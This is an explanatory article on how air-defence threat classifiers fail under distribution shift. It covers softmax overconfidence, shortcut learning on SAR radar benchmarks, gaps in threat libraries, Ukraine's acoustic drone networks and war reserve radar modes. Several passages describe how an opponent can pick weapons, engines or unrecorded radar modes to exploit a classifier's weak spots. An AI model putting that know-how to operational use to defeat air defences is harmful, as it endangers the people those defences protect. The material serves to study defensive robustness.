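# Threat classifiers facing new weapons: distribution shift and the reuse of past engagements

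## What a threat classifier does and what it learns from

A threat classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to assign a sensor track, image or signal to one of a fixed list of object types, such as fighter, airliner, cruise missile or small drone. Air defences need the assignment early because much of what they do next depends on it, and they often have only seconds to act. Training on past examples works as long as new objects resemble the old ones. An opponent therefore has good reason to build a new weapon or to use an old one in a way that nobody has recorded. The data the classifier receives in use then differ from its training data, which machine learning researchers call a distribution shift.

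### From an echo to a proposed shot

Suppose an aircraft approaches a defended port. A search radar sends out pulses, and the echo gives the aircraft's distance and direction. Software links successive echoes into a track, a running estimate of the aircraft's position and speed. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, describes what usually happens next. The system checks the track against the zones in which it may fire. Its operators have drawn up these zones from the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft. Some systems also send a coded radio query ("identification, friend or foe", or IFF) that friendly aircraft answer automatically.

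The type of an object has to be inferred from its track. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) describes a program meant to do this on board a combat aircraft. The program cuts the track into short windows and takes from each the altitude, velocity, acceleration, turn rate and radar cross-section (how large the object appears to a radar). Two classifiers use summary statistics of these features, such as the mean and the spread, and a third, a neural network built for sequences, uses the window itself. Each classifier gives a probability for each of eight types. The program combines the three results, then combines the outcome with those of earlier windows, so the classification becomes more certain as the track gets longer. The program identified the type correctly 88% of the time on data that the team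 generated itself.

Bombers and airliners fly alike and have similar radar cross-sections, and mistaking a bomber for an airliner could have serious consequences. When their probabilities are close, the design moves most of that probability to a combined category, "bomber or airliner". Suppose a classifier with a measured accuracy of 90% gives bomber 0.5, airliner 0.4 and everything else 0.1. The program multiplies each value by 0.9, which leaves 0.45, 0.36 and 0.09, and assigns the remaining 0.1 to general uncertainty. Bomber and airliner now differ by 0.09, a ninth of their sum of 0.81, so each keeps a ninth of its value and the other 0.72 goes to the combined category. The pilot then sees that the aircraft is likely to be one of the two, instead of a near-even choice between them.

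The system next ranks the threats. *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* (Naeem, Masood and colleagues, 2009) describes a scheme that ranks each object by its capability and apparent intent. The type label helps indicate capability, while heading, altitude, speed and the time the object needs to reach the defended asset help indicate intent. Software then proposes a response by solving the weapon-target assignment problem, which *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) defines as allocating a set of interceptors to a set of incoming threats within limits of time and geometry. In the 2009 scheme, the estimated chance of a kill depends on which weapon is paired with which target type, so a wrong label can lead to the wrong interceptor as well as the wrong threat ranking.

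The operating mode determines where a human decides. Bode and Watts describe a manual mode, in which an operator authorises each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself within limits people have set, while an operator supervises and can abort. For several short-range systems, the reported time from detection to engagement in automatic mode is about six seconds, which leaves the operator little time to consider a veto. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) would let a decision aid fire without a human only as a last resort, for instance when several missiles are closing on a ship and the operator has not responded in time. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, distinguishes autonomous weapons, in which a false identification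 can kill directly, from decision-support systems, in which the harm passes through a person who acts on it.

That person mostly works from the label. At a control station of the Patriot, the US Army's main air defence missile system, the operator sees the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three crew members. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) identifies the aircraft as a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. The false labels were "anti-radiation missile" (one that homes in on radars) and "tactical ballistic missile", according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of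 Patriot engagements, which fits two wrong engagements and nine against real ballistic missiles.

The incidents show that a wrong label can affect the later steps that rely on it. They are not evidence about learned classifiers or new weapons, because neither aircraft was new to the coalition and the Board's public summary does not explain how the software assigned types.

### Written libraries and learned models

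The older way to identify an object is to look it up in a threat library, which stores the signatures of known weapons and emitters. Software compares new signals with these signatures. An entry for an enemy radar might give its frequency, the length of its pulses and the interval between them. Analysts write the entries by hand and can correct them. If a signal fits no entry within the permitted tolerance, the lookup can return no match. Naeem and colleagues link such a library, with entries for fighters, helicopters, transport aircraft and other objects, to a second library of the defender's own weapons, so that identifying an object also gives a list of suitable responses.

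A learned classifier is trained on labelled examples instead of relying on signatures that someone wrote down. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a dissertation on military AI by a former naval officer, describes the standard procedure, supervised learning. The developer has inputs *x* (say, tracks) and the correct label *y* for each. A function *h* turns each input into a prediction, a loss function measures how far the prediction is from *y*, and training adjusts *h* over many rounds to reduce the loss. *Simulating the Skies* (Grimes, Green and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at a US defence contractor, compares this to flashcards with the data on the front and the label on the back. A learned model can pick up regularities that no analyst would think to write into an entry, and it copes better with noisy measurements. But it needs many examples, and there is no entry to inspect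 when it goes wrong.

The examples come in several forms:

- **Radar tracks** record movement, as in the eight-type classifier above.
- **Radar images** show an object's shape, built up from many echoes.
- **Radio emissions** can give away the type of a transmitter and sometimes the individual unit, through small flaws in its hardware.
- **Sound** serves mostly under water, where sonar also produces images; Vasankari traces the failure of models in one sonar study to poor sensor data.
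- **Video and infrared** show what a camera would, subject to weather and time of day.

Vasankari argues that the supply and quality of such data hold back military AI more than the algorithms do. Threat data matters most for weapons that an opponent has just introduced, but these have the fewest recordings, if any.

Hand-built models have a different problem, which is delay. In the usual US process for simulating threats, as Grimes and colleagues describe it, intelligence staff define the threat, engineers build a model and calibrate it on flight tests, and accreditation then takes months. An opponent can alter a drone in weeks, so militaries run standing update programmes, including those for the Aegis ship defence system and the F-35 fighter.

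### Two kinds of distribution shift

The training distribution is the mix of objects and conditions that the training examples come from, including how common each is. If a coastal radar recorded mostly airliners at cruising height and a few fighters on exercise, that mix is the training distribution, regardless of what the developers wanted the classifier to do.

Most classifiers are closed-set: they must choose among their known types and cannot answer "unknown". In a neural network this usually follows from the last step of the calculation. The network computes a number *z* for each of *K* types and turns these into probabilities:

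p(type k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The probabilities of the *K* known types add up to one, so none is left for anything else. A classifier whose only types are fighter, bomber and helicopter will label a hypersonic glide vehicle as one of the three. The design of Bhutia and colleagues accounts for uncertainty but is also closed in this sense. The 0.1 set aside in the example above is assigned to the full set of eight types. It means "one of these eight, we cannot tell which", and the method fixes the weight of "none of them" at zero.

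Covariate shift occurs when known types appear under new conditions, such as when a cruise missile that the defender has recorded only head-on over open sea arrives side-on over hills. The classifier may misidentify the missile, but the correct label is still among those it can give. More recordings of the missile from more angles can fix this problem. A new class is an object type absent from the training labels, such as the first glide vehicle in a war where only ballistic missiles had been used. The classifier then has no correct label to give, and more recordings of known types will not add one.

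In practice, the distinction between known and new weapon types is often blurry. Whether an old drone with a new engine and warhead counts as a new type depends on how finely the list divides weapons into types. Even if the drone keeps its old label, the right response to it may change.

Research on identifying radio transmitters makes this distinction explicit. *Online Specific Emitter Identification via Collision-Alleviated Signal Hash* (2025) sorts methods into "novel emitter unaware" ones, which identify only transmitters seen in training, and "novel emitter aware" ones, which put unfamiliar signals into an extra class. *Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors* (2025) treats detecting unknown emitters as a separate task from identifying known ones. Methods for detecting unknown emitters typically score how unusual an input is and flag it if the score passes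 a threshold.

### Why a good test score is silent about a new weapon

Developers usually split one collection of recordings, train the classifier on the larger part and test it on the rest. The score is a sound estimate of how often the classifier will be right on further examples from the same collection. But the test includes no examples of a weapon missing from that collection, so the score would be the same whether the classifier later called that weapon an airliner, a decoy or a ballistic missile.

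Let *A* be the accuracy on known types and *q* the share of objects in use that belong to a new class. A closed-set classifier gets every object of the new class wrong, so it is right on a fraction (1 − *q*)*A* of all objects. The held-out test measures *A* but not *q*. With *A* at 0.98 and one object in ten new, overall accuracy falls to about 0.88. The added errors are all on the new weapon, so in a raid consisting only of that weapon the accuracy is zero.

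The same test can also miss covariate shift. White, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *BladeSEI*, recorded radar pulses from 12 small programmable transmitters to tell the individual units apart. When they trained and tested within one recording session, their best classifier scored above 0.98 out of 1 on strong signals but did little better than guessing on signals no stronger than the noise. They also recorded the same transmitters the next day and again after changing their temperature, so that researchers can measure the effects. The 0.98 score doesn't show how well the classifier would work under either of those conditions or with a thirteenth transmitter.

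### Engagement records and their two uses

Each encounter with an opponent can help fill the gap. An engagement record stores the data from one encounter: what the sensors picked up, what type of object the crew or software took it to be, what they did about it and what outcome they noted. A close public counterpart is the Event Target File, which Grimes and colleagues describe as raw sensor data, mainly radar returns, captured during one event involving an adversary. They count these files among the primary sources of real threat data but still call them a snapshot. By that description, such a file covers only the sensor part of an engagement record. The recorded type and outcome are judgements, perhaps made in a hurry, rather than measurements like radar returns.

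One way to reuse the records is retraining, in which developers add the sensor data and the label to the training set and fit the model again. A single record among many thousands usually changes the model only slightly, and its influence spreads across the whole model, so nobody can locate it afterwards.

The other way is retrieval, which keeps each record intact in a database. When a new object appears, software measures its similarity to each stored case, finds the closest one and uses the action in that record to guide the response. A single record can determine the response the day it is filed, and deleting the record removes its influence. Some record is always the closest, even when it is not very similar, so retrieval without a minimum similarity has the same weakness as a closed-set classifier.

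Suppose a crew uses a gun to shoot down a slow, low-flying object and records it as a drone. After retraining on that record, the classifier gives a slightly higher probability of "drone" to similar tracks. A system that retrieves past engagements may return this one, including the choice of gun, when the next slow, low track appears. Researchers have studied retrieval mainly in software agents that keep a memory of past tasks. There is no public information on whether any air defence system in service works this way.

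### What is public about systems in service

Much else about them is not public either. At least 89 states operate air defences with some automation, yet Bode and Watts had to build their catalogue from press releases, marketing material, think-tank reports and news stories. They warn that nobody outside the programmes can be sure of the exact capabilities. The Defense Science Board published only a short summary of its Patriot inquiry. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, said that one version of the Patriot software did better than its predecessor against some threats and worse against others. The specific threats and the reasons for the differences are in a classified report from 2013.

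Outside researchers also have limited access to data. *PoKER* (2026), a machine learning model that estimates the chance that an air-to-air missile will kill its target, comes with a notice that others cannot fully reproduce its results because the data are classified. Bhutia and colleagues generated their own tracks because no public dataset existed, so their 88% result is for simulated aircraft.

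Procurement documents reveal more, at least about what is missing. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports on a request from the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the US military. The unit wants software that combines video, satellite imagery, radar and intelligence reports and shows results within five seconds, for use by analysts or in fully automated workflows. The request does not show what is already in service, but it does state that existing tools struggle to "keep threat models current".

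## Why a new weapon is given the name of a known one

A closed-set classifier has to label a new weapon as one of its known types, and it often gives that type a high probability. If it instead spread its probabilities evenly over all the known types, an operator might take that as a warning, and an outdated threat model would then do less harm. The high probability comes partly from the arithmetic that produces the probabilities and partly from what the network has learned to rely on.

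### What the probability compares

Researchers call the number *z* that a network computes for each type a logit, and the formula that turns these numbers into probabilities the softmax. Suppose a classifier knows three types and uses a single feature *x*, say speed on some convenient scale. Training has left it with the logits *x*, *x*/2 and 0. Since exp(0) is 1, the probability of the first type is

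p(first type) = exp(x) / (exp(x) + exp(x/2) + 1)

Suppose also that in the training data, objects of the first type had values of *x* around 2, and no object had a value near 8.

| x | First type | Second type | Third type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |

At *x* = 2 the classifier gives the first type a probability of about 0.67. At *x* = 8 the probability rises to about 0.98, although the object is four times as fast as a typical example of that type. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(*x*) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*/2) + exp(−*x*)), which approaches 1 as *x* grows because both exponential terms shrink towards zero. A person would probably start to doubt that such a fast object belonged to the first type, but nothing in the formula represents that doubt.

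The softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by the same factor, which cancels. The logits 8, 4 and 0 therefore give the same probabilities as −8, −12 and −16. If a logit measured how well an object matched a type, the second set would describe an object that matched all three types badly, yet the first type would still get a probability of 0.98. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) write in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* that the softmax measures which known class best explains a sample, not whether the sample should be assigned to any known class.

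The extreme confidence at *x* = 8 in the one-feature example also occurs in larger networks. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks, a very common kind whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. When almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger number, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. The logits there grow at different rates, so the probability of the class with the fastest-growing logit tends to one. The proof requires a mild condition that ordinary training practically always satisfies. In a network built on distances to the training examples, by contrast,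 the probabilities far from those examples become nearly equal.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, as Hein and colleagues point out, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. It is probably more relevant to classifiers that use speed, altitude and acceleration, since a new weapon can far exceed the recorded values.

The one-feature example can mislead for images. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, find that on the usual image benchmarks, low softmax confidence is a fairly good sign that an image is unfamiliar. Depending on the dataset and network, a randomly chosen familiar image gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one in 75% to 99% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. In their explanation, a deep network's later layers respond strongly to the features that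 distinguish the training classes, and an image without those features produces weak responses, so the logits stay close together and the probabilities are more even.

The same team measured two causes of the filter's failures. They trained networks on one of five image collections and used the other four as unfamiliar data. On average, the filter's score fell 4.2 percentage points short of perfect because of extrapolation like that at *x* = 8, together with some overlap between the known classes. It fell another 7.4 points short because the networks gave some familiar and unfamiliar images the same internal features, so no calculation on those features could separate them.

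The second cause is more worrying for weapons. The unfamiliar images in this experiment came from unrelated collections, such as photographs of clothing shown to a network trained on handwritten digits. A new cruise missile is likely to resemble an old one much more closely than clothing resembles digits.

Chen and colleagues tested this harder case with photographs of aircraft. They trained a classifier on 50 variants and showed it 50 others. Among the unknown aircraft to which the classifier gave a probability of at least 0.9, they measured the share that passed an ordinary confidence threshold and so kept the wrong name. This share was 48% with an older image encoder (the part of the network that turns an image into features) and 87% with a much stronger one, even though the share of known aircraft that the system named correctly and accepted rose from 10% to about 50%. The two encoders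 are confident about different sets of images, so the 48% and 87% are not directly comparable, but better features clearly did not remove the problem.

How much accuracy falls depends on how common the new weapon is. A classifier that is right 95% of the time on known types is right only 66.5% of the time when three objects in ten are new, by the earlier formula (1 − *q*)*A*. Suppose it reports about 95% confidence for every object, including new weapons. That confidence matched its accuracy until the new weapon appeared. Now about one label in three is wrong, but the operator still sees about 95% confidence.

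The formula treats accuracy on known types as fixed. In practice, that accuracy can fall too, because a classifier may identify those types by patterns that hold only in its training data.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues call this shortcut learning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under other conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than random guessing when position no longer indicated shape.

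The network could get the right answers from shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and nothing in the training data marked shape as the intended feature. A test on similar pictures could not show which of them the network was using. Geirhos and colleagues describe the same problem in a medical classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there.

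In radar, the best-studied case is MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and the research agency DARPA collected the images in the 1990s using synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes gathered along an aircraft's flight path into a detailed picture of the ground. According to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), more than half of the studies on recognising targets in SAR images still use MSTAR. Good networks have scored near 99% on it for years.

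Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested how well a modern image network could identify a vehicle from the ground around it. Each MSTAR image in the study is 128 pixels square with the vehicle in the middle. Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained and tested the network on these frames. It identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 99.1% with the whole image and 10% for guessing.

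Researchers have known since 2004 that a network can recognise the place instead of the vehicle, because the ground around each vehicle is the same in the training and test images. The 73.3% shows only that the background holds enough information to do this, not that a network trained on whole images uses it, because Shaya trained a separate network for each kind of input. More direct evidence comes from an earlier experiment that Shaya cites, in which blanking the background cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%. Some of that fall may have come from the blanking itself, because the classifier had never seen blanked images in training.

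Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR as a harder replacement. It contains radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, taken from a drone in five scenes (city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil) and at four depression angles. The depression angle is the angle of the radar beam below horizontal, so 15° gives a shallow view and 60° a steep one. One of the official tests splits the images at random into training and test sets. Another trains the classifier on the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tests it on the three cluttered ones.

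Shaya repeated the blanking on both tests, again with a separate network for each input. Every figure is the average of three training runs.

| What the network received | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, random split | ATRNet-STAR, training scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 94.7% | 30.8% |
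| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

In the random split, a network trained on the background alone was right 63.3% of the time. Vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are not always centred, so the position of the blank square might have helped the network identify them. Shaya trained another network on only the outline of the square, and it was right just 5.2% of the time.

Changing the scene reduced accuracy much more. With the whole image, accuracy fell from 96.8% on unseen images of the training scenes to 22.8% on images of new scenes. Removing the background raised accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background had been leading the network to wrong answers there.

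Those eight points are a small part of the fall. With the vehicle alone, accuracy also dropped from 94.7% to 30.8%, and a background shortcut can't explain much of that. Some of the drop may come from surroundings left in the image, because the "vehicle only" square is 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle takes up about 45. The vehicles themselves also look different in clutter. Liu and colleagues show that buildings and trees can hide a vehicle in radar shadow or add their own echoes on top of it. They tested ten networks on the same change of scene, and none got above 33.6%.

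In Shaya's test of SARATR-X, more experience with radar images did not make a network rely less on the background. SARATR-X is a foundation model (a large network trained on general data and then adapted to a task) that had learned from about 180,000 SAR images by filling in parts that its developers had hidden. Given only the background, it scored 5.9 points higher on MSTAR and 4.2 points higher on ATRNet-STAR than the ordinary network, whose earlier training was on photographs. With the whole image the two scored about the same, so the usual benchmark score did not show the difference.

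SARATR-X reached only 16.8% on new scenes. Liu and colleagues had found it slightly better on such scenes than the same family of ordinary network, so the ranking seems to depend on how the models are trained. Pretraining on radar did not solve the problem in either study. Shaya suggests that filling in hidden patches teaches a model a great deal about the texture of terrain, but this explanation is untested.

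These results don't apply directly to air defence radars, since an incoming missile has no field of grass around it, but other regularities could mislead a classifier in the same way. If all the recordings of one missile type came from a single test range, the characteristics of that range's radar or the usual flight path would identify the missile just as well as its own signature. The classifier would pass every test on similar recordings. An opponent could then break the pattern by launching the same missile from a different site or along a different route.

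### A library with a few gaps

Shaya's last experiment comes closest to a threat library in use, which holds most known types under most conditions but lacks a few. When only some types were missing under a set of conditions, the gap hurt those types more than having no recordings of any type under those conditions.

Shaya first measured how much accuracy falls with a change of viewing angle when no type has training images from the test angle. Every network got 230 training images per type, however many angles they came from. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Training on more angles did not help when the total number of images stayed fixed. With the nearest angle 15° away, accuracy was 57.9% with one training angle and 56.3% with three. Adding a distant angle could lower accuracy, because its images replaced more useful ones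 from a nearby angle. More data at every angle might change this, but Shaya did not test it.

The partial-library experiment trains the network on images from two angles, A and B, and tests it at B. Shaya divided the 40 vehicle types into four fixed groups of ten. In each run one group is "missing", meaning that its types have all 230 of their training images at A and none at B. The other thirty types have 115 images at each angle. Each group takes a turn as the missing one, so every type is missing exactly once. The missing types have as many images at A as in the earlier test, so any change in their accuracy must come from what the network learned about the other thirty.

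| Angle A → angle B | Accuracy when no type has images at B | Missing types, when thirty others have images at B | The thirty others | Images of missing types that got the name of one of the thirty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

With a 45° gap between the angles, accuracy on the missing types fell from 22.4% to 9.0%, and in one run to 2.7%. The network gave 89.5% of the images of these types the name of a vehicle it had seen at the test angle. Guessing uniformly among all 40 names would have done so for 75%.

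The pattern is clearer among the errors alone. At the 45° gap, the network misclassified 91% of the images of missing types, and it labelled 89.5% of the images as one of the thirty recorded types. Those labels therefore made up 98% of the errors, compared with the 77% expected if errors were random. The share was 96% at the 30° gap and 84% even at 15°, where overall accuracy barely fell.

The network has probably learned another shortcut. During training, every image taken at 60° belonged to one of the thirty recorded types. The network can therefore reduce its training loss by lowering the logits of the other ten types whenever an image looks as if it came from a steep angle, and no training example penalises this. When a vehicle of one of those ten types then appears at 60°, the angle lowers the logit of its correct type, whatever its shape. The softmax gives most of the probability to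 the thirty recorded types, and the largest share to the one that looks most similar. When no type had training images at 60°, the angle gave no information about the type, so the network had to rely on what it could recognise of the vehicle. Shaya writes that the network "seems to learn" the angle cue, but did not test this separately.

An independent experiment on ordinary pictures tested a cue of this kind. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, on photographs and several styles of drawing. They then tested it on sketches of objects that had not appeared as sketches in training. It named 30.1% of them correctly when its training included no sketches at all. Accuracy fell slightly, to 28.1%, when training included sketches of some of the other objects on the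 list of possible answers.

The team suspected the model had learned that every sketch shows one of the objects it had seen sketched. To check, they replaced those sketches with sketches of objects that were not possible answers, and accuracy rose to 36.9%. Seeing sketches therefore helped, but not when all of them showed rival answers. The initial drop was only two points, far smaller than Shaya's widest gap, and the comparison between 28.1% and 36.9% is stronger evidence.

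The effect can be large in medicine. Kaai, Hossain and Rambhatla (2023), in *Bringing Equity to Classification*, trained a classifier on tissue images from four hospitals, three of which supplied only healthy tissue. It found 96% of the tumours in new images from the original hospitals, but only 49.6% at a fifth hospital, where it classified 99.9% of healthy tissue correctly. When all four hospitals had supplied tumours for training, it found 80.6% of those at the fifth.

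A partial library can look like an improvement to a defender. At the 45° gap, overall accuracy across all 40 types is roughly 54% with the partial library (three quarters of 68.6% plus one quarter of 9.0%), against 22.4% when no type had images at the test angle. Anyone who checked the classifier at 60° would have images of only the thirty types it handles well.

The experiment counted the names that the network gave and did not measure its confidence, though Shaya describes the result as a "confident identification of a different, known vehicle". The arithmetic of the softmax and results like those of Chen and colleagues with aircraft photographs make high confidence plausible, but they do not show how often a network confidently misidentifies radar images of a vehicle missing from its library.

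The study has other limitations. It has a single author, and its partial-library experiment used one network design, one way of grouping the types and three pairs of angles. ATRNet-STAR contains civilian cars, buses and trucks, not weapons. The most important limitation is that the missing types were absent at only one angle. The network had 230 images of each from another angle and could in principle have named them correctly, as it did for 9% of the images at the widest gap between angles. The experiment therefore tests covariate shift in known types. Its closest military parallel is a missile that the defender has recorded on test flights but never in a steep dive.

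The network has no correct name to give a wholly new weapon, so its accuracy on that weapon is zero by construction. The mechanism in Shaya's experiment, in which training teaches the network to lower a weapon's logit, does not apply, because the new weapon has no logit. The influence of familiar conditions may still carry over. If a new weapon arrives at an angle and over terrain that the library covers well, those conditions all point towards the types recorded there.

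Radar operators normally know the viewing angle, so Shaya proposes comparing it with the nearest recorded angle for each candidate type and passing the image to an analyst when the difference is large. This could catch a known missile seen from an unrecorded side. It would not catch a new weapon, because the new weapon has no recorded angles to compare and the known type it is mistaken for may be well recorded from that angle.

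Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, trained a network on five of the ten MSTAR vehicles (a self-propelled gun, three troop carriers and a scout car) and tested it on all ten. The network could only answer with one of those five names, so it misnamed every image of the other vehicles, which included two tanks and a bulldozer. But its confidence, measured as the highest softmax probability, was usually lower for these than for the known vehicles, and a confidence threshold separated the two groups fairly well.

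Then they swapped the groups, training on the tanks, the bulldozer and the rest and treating the gun, carriers and scout car as unknown. The best threshold hardly changed, but the probabilities for known and unknown vehicles now overlapped much more, with many unknown vehicles scoring as high as known ones. Both tests used the same ten vehicles and the same type of network, and differed only in which five vehicles were new, which the opponent decides in a war.

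## How opponents change what the classifier sees

Data can shift without anyone intending it, as when the seasons change the background of a radar picture, airlines buy new aircraft, or sensors age. This drift happens regardless of where a classifier is weak. An opponent in a war can aim a change at a weakness, so even a small change can do far more harm than drift.

### Natural drift and chosen change

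Suppose a classifier knows five weapons and recognises them 99%, 98%, 97%, 95% and 70% of the time. On a test with equal numbers of each, it scores 91.8%. In use, its accuracy depends on what arrives:

accuracy = 0.99 s₁ + 0.98 s₂ + 0.97 s₃ + 0.95 s₄ + 0.70 s₅

Here s₁ to s₅ are the shares of the five weapons among the arriving objects. Natural drift might change these shares a little. For example, if the fifth weapon's share rises from 20% to 25% and the other four shrink equally, accuracy falls to 90.4%. An opponent who knows that the classifier is weakest on the fifth weapon sends only that weapon, and accuracy falls to 70%, although neither the classifier nor any of the weapons has changed.

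If the opponent sends 100 of each of the five weapons, the classifier misidentifies 41 of the 500, and 30 of those are the fifth weapon. If misidentified weapons get through more often, the opponent can see from the damage that the fifth weapon is more effective and send more of it, without knowing how the classifier works or even that there is one. The average error rate over past engagements is then a poor forecast for the next raid.

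Real opponents have less freedom than the one in the five-weapon example. The fifth weapon may be expensive, scarce or slow to build, and a change that helps against one sensor can hurt against another. For example, Russia developed the jet-powered Geran-3 long-range attack drone because Ukraine had learned to intercept 80% to 93% of the propeller-driven Shahed-136 and its Russian version, the Geran-2, according to Euromaidan Press, which cites an interview with a Ukrainian air defence officer. The jet is faster, but it is easier to detect on radar and vulnerable to shoulder-fired missiles. This is a Ukrainian account of Russian motives, and an interception rate reflects guns, missiles and jamming as well as identification. But it describes the kind of choice that the five-weapon example assumes.

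Official reports of Geran-3 attacks first appeared in June 2025, according to Gwara Media's *Fast and almost invisible*. *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a Ukrainian Air Force statement that, fourteen months later, jets made up as many as two-thirds of the drones in some strikes. Propeller drones were still more numerous overall, so a classifier's average accuracy across the whole war could look fine even if it performed poorly in a raid that was two-thirds jets.

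### A new engine and a sound classifier

The jet engine matters particularly to Ukraine's two main acoustic networks, Sky Fortress and Zvook, which find drones by their sound. NSATU's *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), a NATO lessons-learned paper compiled from press reports with the help of AI tools, puts Sky Fortress at about 14,000 sensors and Zvook's coverage at 5% of the country. A sensor costs between $400 and $1,000. The paper reports that defenders brought down 80 of 84 drones in one attack.

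Militarnyi's *NATO Shows Interest in Ukrainian Acoustic Detection Networks for Air Defense* describes Zvook, which uses a curved mirror half a metre across to concentrate sound on a microphone. Software compares the recording with the sounds of cruise missiles, aircraft and drones, and a match reaches the military's control system in less than 12 seconds. Users there can listen to a nine-second recording before they act. The system detects drones at up to 5 km and cruise missiles at up to 7 km, and its operator put the false alarm rate at about 1.6%. That rate does not include threats the system misses.

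DSIAC's *What is an acoustic drone detection system?* explains that a drone's acoustic signature comes from its motor and blades. Learned classifiers use this signature to distinguish the drone from other noise. UNITED24 Media's *Sky Fortress* describes the propeller-driven Shahed's "signature lawnmower hum". Kyiv residents heard a distinct whistling instead during what was probably Russia's first use of the jet version against the city, according to Euromaidan Press. A classifier that had learned to recognise Shaheds by their hum would have much less of it to detect in the jet version.

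Zvook might still raise an alarm for the jet drone, because it also recognises cruise missiles and fighter jets and could match the drone to one of those. The wrong label could, however, prompt a different response from the military. No public account describes how either network handled the first jet drones. AlgorithmWatch's *From cloning actors' voices to detecting missiles* reports that Zvook's engineers constantly train the algorithm and add new sounds, so they may have closed any gap quickly.

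The jet drone's speed also leaves less time to respond, even when the classifier labels it correctly. Euromaidan Press gives the propeller model's speed as 185 km/h, at which it covers 5 km in about 97 seconds. Gwara Media gives the jet's top speed as 370 km/h and Euromaidan Press gives 550 to 600 km/h, so the jet covers the same distance in 30 to 49 seconds. Zvook takes up to 12 seconds to deliver the alarm. This comparison assumes that the microphones detect both drones at the same distance, but they may detect the jet from nearer or farther away.

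### A known radar in an unrecorded mode

An opponent can also change the signal of a weapon that the defender already knows. A radar can transmit on several frequencies and in several patterns. Armed forces keep some of these settings, called war reserve modes, unused in peacetime so that nobody can record them. A war reserve mode helps most the first time it is used, because the other side can then record it.

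Opponents hold some modes back, so the gap in a threat library is systematic. Peacetime recordings, and any tests that developers build from them, contain only the modes that the opponent was willing to show. Collecting more such recordings makes the classifier better at those modes but still leaves out the reserved ones.

A possible case comes from 2022, when American F-35 fighters were patrolling NATO's eastern flank around the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and recording the emissions of radars and missile sites. Colonel Craig Andrle, whose wing supplied the aircraft, told Air Force Times (2023) that he knew from intelligence that a certain site was an SA-20, NATO's name for a version of the Russian S-300 air defence system. The jet did not identify it as one. He explained that the SA-20 was operating "potentially, in a war reserve mode that we haven't seen before".

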